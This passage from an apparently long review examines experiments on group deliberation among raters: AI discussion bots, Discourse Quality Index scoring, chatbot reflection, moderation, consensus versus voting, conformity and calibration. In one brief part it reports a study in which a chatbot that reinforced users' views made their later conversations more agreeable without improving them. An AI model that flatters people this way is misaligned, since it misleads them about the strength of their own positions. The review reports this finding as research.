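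Counting arguments is a clear improvement on counting words, and these experiments had hundreds of groups instead of 12. But the count still depends on the list. An argument that no expert had mentioned wouldn't count, and a remark about quick diagnosis might count twice, because the list has separate entries for the speed and the timeliness of diagnosis. The count also depends on another language model, which matched each comment to the listed arguments. Two of the researchers agreed with its decisions on 80% of a sample of 100 comments.

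ArgumentBot also drew its suggestions from the same list. It posted three arguments in each discussion, and in the first experiment the participants' own total rose by 1.5, so they could have produced the whole increase by repeating half of its arguments. Vuk and colleagues leave open how much of the effect came from repetition and how much from new ideas that the messages prompted. In one transcript, ArgumentBot mentioned that AI can spot rare symptoms, and a participant immediately agreed and added that AI would have much larger databases. In another, participants were discussing unreliability and job losses when ArgumentBot raised the difficulty of fitting AI into existing healthcare systems, but they went on talking about jobs and efficiency.

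Borrowed arguments could still help raters. If nobody in a group remembers the rule about national office in the Bush example, a program that posts it gives them a reason they lacked. For such a task, the labelling rules would provide a ready-made list of arguments, but that list won't include an unexpected reading of the sentence.

Vuk and colleagues had also expected participation to become more balanced, but report that it didn't. However, their test could hardly have detected a change. They divided each person's number of comments by the group's average and compared these ratios between conditions. The ratios average 1 in any complete group, however unequally its members participate. If four people write five comments each, every ratio is 1. If one person writes 17 comments and the others write one each, the ratios are 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which also average 1. A measure of spread,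 like the standard deviation that Kim and colleagues used, would have shown such a difference.

Participants' own ratings were mixed. Under every label in both experiments, people who had chatted with Alex reported encountering more new arguments, but they didn't rate the range of viewpoints as any wider. In the second experiment, they also felt that group members had less equal opportunities to contribute.

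Perceived representativeness fell too. This measure averages participants' ratings of how well the discussion represented their own views, how freely they could speak and how far the discussion included marginalised groups' perspectives. In the second experiment, it fell by 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations under three of the four labels. The fall of 0.07 under the fourth, plain "Alex", wasn't significant. The first experiment showed a similar but weaker pattern, with a borderline fall of 0.11 when Alex was a moderator.

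Vuk and colleagues suggest that the messages may have distracted people who already had too little time, especially because the program chose arguments without regard to what they were discussing. The list also contained expert and mainstream ideas, so people with fringe opinions may have felt further outnumbered. A program that chose relevant arguments might avoid the distraction, but it would be less able to lead a group to new ideas.

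### Scoring messages with the Discourse Quality Index

A long list of arguments doesn't show whether anyone answered them. The Discourse Quality Index (Steenbergen and colleagues, 2003) measures how people justify their positions and treat opposing ones. It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of good public debate. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adapted the index to online chat. The scorer first decides whether each message is about the policy under discussion, then scores the relevant ones on seven dimensions.

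Here are two invented messages about whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. The short one is "I'm against it." The long one replies to a supporter: "You're right that it could find missing children, and that matters. But the cameras make mistakes, so innocent people would get stopped. Could we allow it only with a warrant?"

| Dimension and range | How scoring works | Short message | Long message |
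|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, 0–1 | 1 for responding to someone else's points | 0 | 1 |
| Level of justification, 0–3 | 1 for a reason without a clear link to the conclusion, 2 for a complete justification, 3 for two | 0 | 2 |
| Content of justification, 0–2 | 0 for appealing to a group's own interests, 1 for a neutral statement, 2 for appealing to the common good or the needs of the worst off | 1 | 1 |
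| Respect for groups, 0–2 | 0 for only negative remarks about people the policy affects, 1 for neither praise nor criticism, 2 for a positive remark | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for demands, 0–2 | The same scale, applied to other people's proposals | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments, 0–3 | 0 for ignoring them, 1 for disparaging them, 2 for acknowledging them neutrally, 3 for valuing them | 0 | 3 |
| Constructive politics, 0–2 | 0 for sticking to a position, 1 for a compromise on another issue, 2 for seeking common ground on this one | 0 | 2 |
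| Total | | 3 | 11 |

The table simplifies the third dimension, on which a message can receive more than one code. The short message gets its three points just for being neutral. The long message gets five of its 11 points for making a concession and proposing a compromise, which is courteous in a political discussion but may be irrelevant to a factual question.

The index also doesn't check facts, so the long message would still score 11 if facial recognition never made mistakes. A rater who pointed to the decisive evidence in the Litvinenko sentence, the words "his home", without explaining why it mattered would score poorly, while a rater who invented an elaborate and courteous case for the wrong label could score very well.

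### Reflecting before the discussion

Li and colleagues used the index to test whether people discuss better if they first examine their own views. They put 1,173 Americans into groups of three. Each group spent ten minutes, without AI, discussing one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), an end to federal funding for public broadcasters, or police use of live facial recognition.

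Beforehand, each participant spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot about the main reason for their view, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others worked alone, writing down their thoughts on the same questions. The rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral, keep its replies short and neither praise nor criticise anyone's position.

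The following table gives the differences in the groups' average scores, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | All 391 groups | 303 groups with both sides | 88 groups without opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot compared with video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Chatbot compared with writing alone | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Writing alone compared with video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

A gain of 0.31 standard deviations means that about 62% of the groups that had used the chatbot scored above the median video group. In the index's own units, the gain was 0.23 points per message, equivalent to about one message in four scoring one point higher. For comparison, the two sample messages above are eight points apart. No single dimension differed significantly between the chatbot and video groups, but justification, respect for counterarguments and consensus-building each rose by about 0.2 standard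 deviations, which together raised the total.

Reflection plausibly helps mainly when people disagree, since people can respond well to counterarguments only if someone makes them. But the evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks in the table. For groups without opposing views, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.27 points to a gain of 0.32, which includes the 0.27-point gain in groups with both sides. The groups without opposing views also discussed only broadcasting or facial recognition, because Li and colleagues found both opponents and supporters for every Medicaid group. Some of the contrast could therefore come from the topics.

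Members of groups without opposing views also became more extreme during the discussion, moving from 2.08 to 2.39 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (the strongest possible opinion), while people in groups with both sides barely moved. An organiser who wants a wider range of arguments may therefore gain more by putting people who disagree in the same group than by improving how like-minded people talk.

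Google's Gemma, the language model that had run the reflection chats, also scored the messages, so it might have favoured a style it had encouraged. A second Google model scored the same messages, and the two models' group scores correlated at 0.88. Human raters scored a sample of 108 messages, and their total scores for the relevant ones correlated with Gemma's at 0.70. For respect for groups, the correlation was only 0.05. The total is therefore usable for comparing many groups, but the scores for some individual dimensions are not very informative.

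Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two participants who strongly opposed facial recognition on privacy grounds. One wrote alone and then contributed short anecdotes about police abuse, averaging 3.8 points a message. The other had discussed the public-safety case with the chatbot. In the group, this person acknowledged that the technology could help find criminals and missing people, then explained why the risks mattered more, and averaged 7.4 points. Neither became less opposed. The researchers chose the pair to show what a higher score looks like, so the comparison isn't separate evidence that the method works.

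Having people write alone takes far fewer resources than a chatbot conversation, and DebateBot's structure includes it. Here it didn't measurably improve the discussions. It lowered people's ratings of their own understanding of the policy, probably because many wrote down gaps in their knowledge, but it also left them with slightly more extreme positions than people who had watched the video.

Before the discussion, participants who had used the chatbot reported understanding opponents' reasons better than participants in the other two groups did, and feeling more empathy for opponents than people who had written alone. The differences were small (0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations). By the end of the discussion, chatbot users' ratings of understanding and empathy were not significantly higher than those of people who had watched the video. About 30% of chatbot users changed their rating of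 the policy before they met their group, compared with 17% of people who had watched the video, but the average change over the whole session was about the same in both groups. The chatbot seems to have led people to do some of their rethinking before the discussion instead of during it.

A less neutral chatbot can have different effects. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for discussion by talking to a chatbot that opposed their views, reinforced them or gave arguments on both sides. After the chat, 59% of those with the opposing chatbot had changed their position, compared with 31% of those who heard both sides.

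After talking with a chatbot that reinforced their views, a balanced one, or one that opposed them, participants discussed the topic with a research assistant who followed a script. Those whose chatbot had reinforced their views expressed agreement in 49% of the exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. An observer could mistake these friendlier conversations for better ones, even though the chatbot had only told people they were right.

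### When moderation becomes intrusive

Moderators have to decide how often to step in. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (Perrault and Zhang, 2019) compared light and heavy moderation among 510 Singaporeans who discussed population policy for three weeks in six online forums. In the three lightly moderated forums, moderators did little more than post the opening messages, remove duplicates and hide offensive posts. In the three heavily moderated forums, they also welcomed each new contributor with a link to the rules, dealt with inappropriate posts more actively, and updated a visual map every day with the contributions they considered good. In the lightly moderated forums, software added all posts to the map.

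Participants in the heavily moderated forums rated one another's claims as less valid and citizen deliberation as a less legitimate way to make policy. They also rated the procedure as less fair, but this difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p was between 0.05 and 0.1). All three effects were tiny, with moderation accounting for about 1% of the variation in ratings.

Each combination of moderation and opinion mix had only one forum, so a few talkative or quarrelsome members could have shaped the results. Where opinions were mixed, the lightly moderated forum had 2,162 posts and the heavily moderated one had 893. Where most people opposed current policy, the lightly moderated forum had 1,147 posts and the heavily moderated one had 1,324.

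The heavy version also combined several changes, so the experiment can't show whether people disliked the welcome messages, the selective map or something else. Perrault and Zhang point out that the political context in Singapore may have made people suspicious of active moderators. They recommend minimal moderation. That may be sound advice for political forums, but it needs more evidence before anyone applies it to groups of raters.

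Perceived fairness also depended on who else was in the forum. It averaged 3.85 out of 5 where most participants supported current policy, 3.69 where opinions were mixed and 3.55 where most opposed it. All the forums used the same platform and gave people the same opportunities to post, so ratings of a procedure can partly reflect how people feel about the subject or one another.

A more recent experiment suggests that an AI facilitator can also do better by saying less. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a facilitator trained to improve its own methods used 29% fewer words than an expert-designed one. Participants described the trained facilitator as patient and neutral, and liked that it left the group room to talk. Some complained that the expert-designed one had directed follow-up questions to only one or two members. But participants rated their groups as equally productive with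 either facilitator, and the two also differed in what they said, so brevity alone may not explain the preference.

### Whether groups reach better answers

Measured diversity, observed quality and perceived quality do not always rise together. Groups with ArgumentBot made more arguments, but their members felt less represented. Reflection with a chatbot raised the quality a scorer could observe, but by the end participants reported little more understanding of the other side than people who had watched a video. Members of a group can also feel well represented because they already agree.

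None of the experiments with DebateBot, ArgumentBot, guided reflection or the Singapore forums measured correctness, because they used questions with no official answer, such as whether a car should sacrifice its driver. To learn whether a broader discussion leads to better answers, researchers need tasks with a known best choice.

Psychologists often use a *hidden profile* task, in which each member of a group receives different facts and the best choice becomes clear only when the group combines them. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), AI facilitation led groups to share more information but didn't significantly change their decisions.

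A later experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), had a better result. Among 138 groups of three choosing a job candidate, AI facilitation raised the share that agreed on the best one from 32.6% to 56.5%. The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings or the correct choice, so it couldn't have steered the groups towards the answer. It may have helped members pay attention to what the others knew, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

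The two results are compatible, because a group has to use the information its members share as well as hear it. Sharing can even do harm, as in Bauer and Haret's nine-piece example, where a count of contributions would have shown an improvement. Rather than count contributions, a project that wants correct labels should test its facilitator on a sample of cases with known answers and compare the results with those of groups that discuss the same cases without a facilitator.

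## Ending the discussion: consensus, revised individual answers or a vote

A discussion can produce a result in three ways. The group can agree on one answer and report it, which is a *consensus*. Its members can each answer again alone, and the organiser can keep these *revised individual answers* separate or average them. Or the organiser can hold a *vote* and take the answer with the most support. Because a vote doesn't need a discussion, it is also the benchmark for judging whether the discussion was worth having.

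In a *confidence-weighted vote*, raters also state how sure they are, and each vote counts in proportion to that number. Two people who are 90% sure outweigh three who are 50% sure by 180 to 150.

### Five raters, four answers

Suppose five raters discuss how toxic a comment is, on a scale from 0 to 5. Two think a phrase in it is a slur. The other three have never come across the phrase and are only half convinced. The group settles on a compromise score of 3, and each rater then privately gives a final score and a confidence rating.

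| Rater | Private score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 95% |
| B | 4 | 90% |
| C | 1 | 55% |
| D | 1 | 50% |
| E | 1 | 45% |

| Ending | Result |
|---|---|
| Consensus | 3 |
| Average of the revised individual answers | 2.2 |
| Majority vote | 1 |
| Confidence-weighted vote (185 to 150) | 4 |

Only the weighted vote gives the right score if the phrase is a slur and should be scored 4. If A and B have confused it with another word and the right score is 1, the plain vote produces that score and the weighted vote is furthest from it.

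Nobody in the group believes the comment deserves a 3. An organiser who has the private scores can calculate the other three results and see that the group is split, but an organiser who has only the consensus can do neither. When groups in the DebateBot experiment talked without the program's help, more than a third of private answers contradicted the stated consensus.

### Four groups against a crowd of thousands

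*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known comparison of these endings, an experiment with 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. A researcher on stage asked eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People had 20 seconds to write down each estimate and their confidence in it. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to reach a consensus on four of the questions, while a sixth person recorded the group's answers without taking part. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

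Many groups had incomplete answer sheets, so the main analysis covers the 280 groups with valid data from all five members. Navajas and colleagues repeatedly drew groups at random, averaged their consensus estimates and compared the result with averages of individual first estimates.

| Average of consensus estimates | Average of first estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 groups | The same number of people (5 or 10) | Consensus no better |
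| 3 groups | 15 people | Consensus more accurate |
| 4 groups | 20 people | Consensus more accurate |
| 4 groups | All 1,400 people | Consensus error 49.2% lower |
| 4 groups of students, tested later in a laboratory | All 5,180 people | Consensus more accurate |

Averages of people's revised individual estimates were more accurate overall than averages of consensus estimates from the same groups, although this varied by question. The revised estimates had 31% less error than people's first ones. Taking each revised estimate from a different group gave 26% less error, on average, than taking the same number of estimates from complete groups. Averaging the revised estimates of just five people from five different groups was more accurate than averaging everyone's first estimates.

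How can four answers beat 1,400? Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it can't remove an error that people share. If estimates are independent, the expected squared error of an average of n of them is

b² + s²/n,

where b is their shared bias and s² is their variance. Suppose that first estimates have a bias of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, while consensus estimates have a bias of 5 and a standard deviation of 15. These invented figures give the following errors.

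| Groups | People | Squared error, first estimates | Squared error, consensus estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 180 | 250 |
| 2 | 10 | 140 | 138 |
| 3 | 15 | 127 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 120 | 81 |
| 280 | 1,400 | 100 | 26 |

Adding more first estimates never brings the error below 100, because the bias remains. The average of four consensus estimates has an error below 100. A single consensus estimate has a larger error than the average of five first estimates, because one group can easily be far off.

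The real data show a similar pattern. Consensus estimates were less biased than the averages of the same groups' first estimates (p = 0.03). After discussion, estimates were closer together within each group but further apart between groups. The same may have happened in the grant panels that Pier and colleagues studied. In Buenos Aires, however, the researchers could average the estimates of several groups, so the groups' errors partly cancelled out.

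The results are less certain than the reported p-values suggest, some of which are as small as 10⁻⁹⁶. Those p-values come from comparing 1,000 random draws from the same 280 groups, and a computer can make any number of draws. They are weak evidence that the result would hold for other people or for more than four questions. A plain average is also fairly easy to beat when a few people guess wildly, and Navajas and colleagues removed only the most extreme answers. Replications by other teams are better evidence.

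### What the groups did with their minute

A second look alone doesn't seem to explain much of the improvement. For questions that groups hadn't discussed, averaging people's second estimates instead of their first reduced error by less than 3%. This comparison isn't quite fair, because people had an extra minute to think about the questions they discussed.

Groups might also have followed a simple rule for combining their first estimates. Navajas and colleagues calculated what each group would have answered under seven such rules. One was the plain average, and three ignored or gave less weight to estimates far from the rest. Of the other three, one favoured the most confident member, one weighted members in proportion to their confidence, and one favoured those who later changed their estimates least. The groups' real answers were more accurate than those produced by any of these rules.

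The third explanation is that people reasoned together. In the laboratory experiment, 100 students rated how much different procedures had contributed to their consensus. Sharing arguments and reasoning together averaged 7.7 out of 10. But following whoever sounded most confident also scored between 6.0 and 6.9, depending on the question. People's accounts of how they reached a decision are also often unreliable.

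Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, studied what groups say during discussion. They put 500 people into text chats in groups of four, with five minutes for each question. As in Buenos Aires, consensus was more accurate than the average of the group's first estimates, this time with 39% less error.

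The researchers distinguish two ways of reaching consensus. Suppose four people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres tall. They could drop the extremes and average the other two guesses, which gives 350 metres. Or they could ignore their first guesses, compare the tower to a 100-storey building and allow 3.5 metres per storey, which also gives 350. The second method is called Fermi estimation.

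Trained readers rated how much each conversation relied on each method. Groups that broke the problem into parts made smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), so the method accounted for only about 4% of the variation in error. Members of these groups hadn't been more accurate before the discussion.

In a second experiment, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues randomly assigned 60 groups either to break the problem into parts or to share and combine their first estimates. Breaking it into parts led to smaller errors, but the difference was modest (0.26 standard deviations) and only just significant (p = 0.04). The test also seems to treat a group's answers to different questions as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

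A third experiment addressed the possible effect of thinking time. All 160 participants were told to break the problem into parts, but half worked in groups of four and half worked alone, typing out their calculations. Participants improved in both conditions, but those in groups improved more. Together, the three experiments make joint reasoning a plausible explanation for part of the groups' advantage, though they don't show that it explains all of it.

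Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend to questions whose answers are categories, which include most labelling. Raters can split a labelling problem into steps. For the Bush sentence, they could first ask whether he holds national office and then whether the rules let them infer his residence from that. But a mistake in one step can reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question, whereas in a numerical estimate it may only shift the answer somewhat, and another mistake may offset it.

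### Discussion after a debate

People may gain much less from discussion if they have already read the arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had 507 people judge claims about science and technology that few of them were likely to know much about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them before losing interest. (It banned them.)

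The experiment had five versions. In the human-discussion version, each participant chose between two statements, read a written debate in which two copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite sides, and chose again. Participants then discussed the question in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator, and each made a final individual choice. In another version, each participant held the discussion with two other AI models, one arguing for each statement.

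Carro and colleagues also calculated how groups would have done by voting. They formed the group decisions from answers people had already given, some in the discussion version and some in a version where people read the debate and judged alone.

| Ending | What the percentage counts | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion among people | Individuals | 51.97% | 62.99% | 62.20% |
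| Discussion with two AI models | Individuals | 50.48% | 54.29% | 57.14% |
| Majority vote | Groups | 43.06% | 62.50% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote | Groups | 45.83% | 65.28% | |

The figures for discussion among people are consistent with 127 participants, of whom 80 were right before they talked and 79 afterwards. Among those who talked with the AI models, the number of right answers rose from 57 to 60 out of 105, which is not a significant change.

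Voting was right most often, but the sample is too small to show that a weighted vote is better than a plain one, or that either is better than discussion. The voting percentages fit a total of 72 groups, so the weighted vote was right for 47 groups and the plain vote for 45. With so few groups, the margin of error on the weighted vote's 65.28% is about 11 points in either direction.

Counting groups instead of individuals also makes the improvement from voting look larger. The accuracy of the people whose answers went into the votes rose from about 47% before the debate to 61% after it, a gain of 13 points, while majority accuracy rose by 19 points. By Condorcet's formula, a majority vote pushes accuracy further from 50% in either direction, so it can magnify an improvement among individuals.

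Voting added little to the accuracy individuals reached after the debate. If three independent raters are each right 61% of the time, their majority should be right about 66% of the time, but the actual figure was 62.5%. The shortfall could be due to chance or to shared mistakes, since one persuasive but wrong argument can mislead several raters.

These results are compatible with those from Buenos Aires, where people started with little more than their own guesses and first heard anyone else's reasoning in discussion. The judges in the later experiment had already read three rounds of argument for each side, so another participant was less likely to offer something new. Much like the judges of the alien story, they also had no source to check the debaters' claims against. The experiment is good evidence that a short discussion adds little to a debate, but it doesn't measure how discussion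 affects people who haven't read a debate.

### Giving in to the group

*Conformity* means changing an answer because other people disagree with it, without being persuaded by their reasons. Group members' answers moving closer together doesn't prove that they conformed. In Buenos Aires, participants revised their estimates towards the group's consensus, which was usually sensible because the consensus was more accurate.

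Conformity can leave a group's accuracy unchanged while destroying useful information. If three independent raters are each right 60% of the time, all three initially agree in 28% of cases, and they are right in 77% of those. If the odd one out then gives in whenever they split two to one, every case ends in agreement and the group is right 64.8% of the time, the same as with a majority vote. But agreement no longer identifies the answers that are more likely to be right, because it now occurs in every case.

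If everyone follows the first speaker, the group loses even the benefit of a vote. Private second estimates, as in the IDEA protocol, reduce the pressure to give in, but they can't correct false beliefs that people have already formed during the discussion.

### Following the most confident person

When people can't tell who knows the answer, they tend to listen to whoever sounds sure. Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied when this works. They analysed 969 face-to-face discussions by 211 teams about numerical questions, such as distances, historical dates and stock prices. Silver and Mellers told Knowledge at Wharton that participants entered an estimate and their confidence in it, talked for two or three minutes, and then entered a new estimate without having to agree. The researchers compared each team's average estimate before and after the discussion.

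Discussion helped some groups and hurt others. It was more likely to help when the group was *collectively calibrated*, meaning that its more accurate members were also its more confident ones. Only relative confidence matters, so a group in which everyone is far too confident can still be collectively calibrated if the best judge is the most confident.

Suppose three people guess 90, 150 and 180 for a quantity that is really 100. The plain average is 140. If their confidence ratings are 80%, 50% and 30%, the confidence-weighted average is about 126, which is closer to the truth. If the ratings are reversed, it is about 154. A group that defers to its most confident member shifts its answer in the same direction, even if nobody calculates an average.

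Groups that discussed the Linda problem could overrule a confident member who was wrong, because someone could prove the right answer. When the question is about a date that members only half remember, nobody can prove the answer in this way.

Groups are also poor at noticing when a discussion has failed. Silver told Knowledge at Wharton that groups became more confident about 90% of the time, but more accurate only about 55% to 60% of the time. So in at least 30% of discussions, confidence rose but accuracy didn't. Mellers suggests that members think of a reason they could be wrong, hear everyone's estimate, and change their own only for reasons they trust. At the time of the interview, she and Silver were still testing whether such advice works.

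A confidence-weighted vote also depends on calibration. According to *Group Discussions Improve Competence Calibration*, people's ratings of their own competence usually match their accuracy so poorly that weighting estimates by these ratings does worse than simple averaging. After people had discussed unrelated problems in groups, their ratings became more informative, and weighted estimates matched or beat prediction markets, in which people bet on the answer. Discussing practice problems may therefore help people judge their own competence, even if they answer the actual questions alone.

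The judges who read AI debates were reasonably well calibrated. About 61% of all their answers after the debate were right, compared with 74% of those given with at least 75% confidence. Even so, weighting answers by confidence changed the overall result by only two groups. Before relying on weights, a project should use cases with known answers to check that its more confident raters are right more often.

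### Facts that only one person knows

A group that avoids conformity and misplaced trust can still fail because nobody mentions the decisive fact. Hidden profile tasks test for this failure. Psychologists usually run them with small groups, but Tausczik and Boons (*Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, 2018) ran one with online crowds of 30.

Each crowd had to choose the best of four job candidates, who had taken 18 skill tests. Each participant saw the results of nine tests. In each crowd, twenty people knew each common result, ten knew each infrequent result, and one knew each unique result. All 18 results together favoured one candidate, but only a third of the crowd saw results that pointed to that candidate. The rest saw results that pointed to one of two wrong candidates, so a vote without discussion would have ended in roughly a three-way tie.

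| Type of test result | Number | People who knew each one | Share that the average crowd mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 12 | 20 | 21% |
| Infrequent | 3 | 10 | 26% |
| Unique | 3 | 1 | 5% |

On average, the 13 crowds in the analysis mentioned only 19% of the results. They started proposing decisions before they discussed the evidence, and just 3% of messages contained a specific result. People preferred to give totals, as in "I only see 3 pluses for A I see 5 for C". Totals are quick to type but don't show which results were counted. If two people each report five pluses for C, they may have counted the same five tests, in which case the crowd will count that evidence twice.

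The crowds did better than this might suggest, but their success depended on how the researchers determined each crowd's answer. Participants could come and go, and each reported the crowd's decision when they left.

| Way of reading the crowd's answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Decision that most members reported | 77% (10 of 13 crowds) |
| Individual members' reports | 62% |
| Decision mentioned most often in the discussion | 62% (8 of 13 crowds) |
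| Decision in the highest-rated message | 46% (6 of 13 crowds) |

The range from 77% to 46% comes from the same 13 discussions. That is a difference of four crowds, too few to rank the methods reliably, but it does show that a crowd may not have a single "consensus". 29% of participants reported a different group decision from the one most of their crowd reported. The dominant decision also changed over time in five crowds, going from right to wrong in four of them. An organiser who reads the last few messages or the most popular message could easily get a different answer from an organiser who asks every member.

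Changing how a discussion ends doesn't help if nobody mentioned a relevant fact, because the group can't take account of it in either a vote or private second answers. Members need to share such facts earlier, for instance by each listing their evidence before anyone proposes an answer.

### When independent ratings are enough

If no rater has special information, combining independent answers may work as well as a discussion and cost less. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs and magnetic resonance imaging* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) tested this with images of the lower spine. Thirteen chiropractors and radiologists separately examined 300 X-rays, 50 of which showed a serious problem such as a fracture, tumour or infection. Another 14 examined MRI scans. The researchers then sorted the raters' answers into simulated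 groups and took each group's majority answer.

They measured accuracy with Youden's index,

sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that raters identify as abnormal and specificity is the share of normal images that they identify as normal. The index is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. A rater who catches 70% of problems and clears 90% of normal images scores 0.6.

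For the X-rays, Kurvers and colleagues simulated 250 groups for each size of three, five, seven and nine raters. Every group had a higher index than its average member, and the largest improvement came between one rater and three. Voting was less reliable at catching problems, and some groups of three or five had no higher sensitivity than their average member. This makes sense because a majority vote misses a faint fracture when most raters miss it.

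A group can outperform its average member more easily than its best one. Kurvers and colleagues cite earlier research on visual judgments and on the diagnosis of breast and skin cancer, which found that a combined decision can be more accurate than the best individual's if the raters are similarly accurate, but is less accurate if they differ substantially.

| Accuracy of the three raters | Best rater | Majority vote |
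|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 89.6% |
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 90% | 79.2% |

In the second group, the two weaker raters can outvote the expert. An organiser who knows who the expert is should use that person's answers. To identify the expert, the organiser needs to test the raters on cases with known answers, and should then retest the top scorer on new cases, since a high score on one set can be luck. The workshops on expert status found that reputation is a poor substitute for such tests.

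Discussion could help the second group more, because the expert might explain what the others missed. But it will help only if the others can recognise the better argument, and it could hurt if one of the weaker raters is more confident. For the first group, a vote is hard to improve on as long as the raters make different mistakes. The spinal-imaging raters never discussed their cases, so the study can't show whether discussion would have done even better. A project can test this on its own cases with known answers by recording each rater's answer before the discussion, then checking whether the group's final answer is right more often than a vote on those first answers.

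## Which cases stay unresolved after discussion

With two labels and an odd number of raters, a vote always produces a winner, but a discussion can leave the raters as divided as they were at the start. Schaekermann and colleagues designed their 2018 experiment to find out when this happens. They compared a task that had official rules with one that had no agreed definition, had many groups discuss the same cases, and let raters declare a case "irresolvable".

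### Four sessions in one afternoon

The relation task used 40 sentences about where people had lived or died, taken from the MicroTalk study, and 25 of them had a known right answer. The sarcasm task used the 40 shortest Amazon product reviews on which five earlier raters had split three to two. Raters in the relation task saw the official definition next to each sentence, while some in the sarcasm task complained that they had no instructions on what makes a review sarcastic.

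The 316 crowdworkers in the main version went through four stages, which began an hour apart:

1. Each rater labelled ten cases alone, highlighted the words that supported each label and predicted how many other people would agree.
2. The system put raters into groups of three, with exactly one member disagreeing with the other two about each disputed case. Everyone had to write at least one comment per case in a text chat, under pseudonyms such as "Joyful Joliot".
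3. An hour later, raters read one another's comments and wrote at least one more. Each then privately chose a final label or "irresolvable", and said what had caused the disagreement.
4. Raters saw the group's final answers and explained why it had or hadn't agreed.

Each stage took about 15 minutes and paid $1, with another $2 for completing all four. Raters with fewer than ten disputed cases got extra cases to label, so nobody could shorten the later stages by guessing what the others would say.

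Schaekermann and colleagues also offered each rater 50 cents for every disputed case on which the whole group chose the experts' answer, which could be "irresolvable". They wanted raters to change their answers only if they were convinced, but this bonus also rewards giving in. A rater who expects both partners to answer yes can earn it only by answering yes too, since a no would earn nothing even if it were right. Private answers weaken this incentive because raters couldn't be sure what the others would choose. Few cases had an expert answer, so the researchers ended up paying the bonus to every group that agreed on a label.

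Of the 316 raters, 78.2% completed all four stages, and most of the others left after the first. The researchers discarded 110 of the 418 groups because too few members remained or because the lone dissenter had left. The other 308 were 206 complete trios and 102 pairs whose members disagreed. The pairs were trios that had lost a member, not smaller groups created by random assignment.

### What raters blamed and what they foresaw

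Raters could choose from six causes of disagreement, which overlap with the four causes (slips, missing context, unclear rules and differing values). The two tasks differed significantly on three of the six.

| Cause | Relation task, before discussion | Sarcasm task, before discussion | Relation task, after discussion | Sarcasm task, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 49% | 4% | 24% | 4% |
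| Contradictory evidence | 18% | 43% | 11% | 23% |
| Fuzzy definition | No significant difference | No significant difference | 28% | 43% |

The figures before and after discussion aren't directly comparable, because at first only raters who expected disagreement had to name a cause. Comparing the tasks is more informative. Sarcastic reviews often mix sincere-sounding praise with absurd exaggeration, so it makes sense that raters saw evidence pointing both ways. The complaints about missing context in the relation task are more surprising, because the rules told raters not to rely on information outside the sentence. If the sentence doesn't support the relation, the right answer is therefore no, but many raters seem to have treated the missing information as a reason for doubt.

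Raters weren't good at predicting where others would disagree. The researchers took the ten most disputed cases in each task and counted a case as divided if the votes didn't differ significantly from an even split. Seven of the reviews in the sarcasm task and three of the sentences in the relation task were divided. The researchers then averaged the share of divided cases and the share of other cases that raters identified correctly, so random guessing would score 50%. Raters scored 61% in the relation task and no better than chance in the sarcasm task.

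Raters also failed to recognize divided cases more often than agreed ones, and they expected most people to disagree with their answer in fewer than 1% of predictions. Asking raters to flag disputes in advance takes little effort, but a project that discusses only the flagged cases will overlook many other disputed ones.

### The odds of agreement

Schaekermann and colleagues used logistic regression to find out what predicted whether a case was resolved. This method estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the other factors constant. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When a factor with coefficient b rises from 0 to 1, the odds are multiplied by eᵇ.

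Groups were less likely to agree when a larger share of their members called the case subjective, meaning that the answer depends on personal taste. The coefficient was −2.16, so the odds of agreement when everyone calls the case subjective are about 0.12 (e^−2.16) times the odds when nobody does. If a group in which nobody calls the case subjective has a 75% chance of agreeing (odds of 3 to 1), the chance falls to about 59% when one of three members calls it subjective and to about 26% (odds of 0.35 to 1) when all of them do.

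The following table applies the same assumed starting point of 75% to each factor separately.

| Change | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Chance of agreeing | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members call the case subjective, instead of none | −2.16 | 0.12 | 26% | 6–64% |
| All blame a fuzzy definition, instead of none | −1.45 | 0.23 | 41% | 20–67% |
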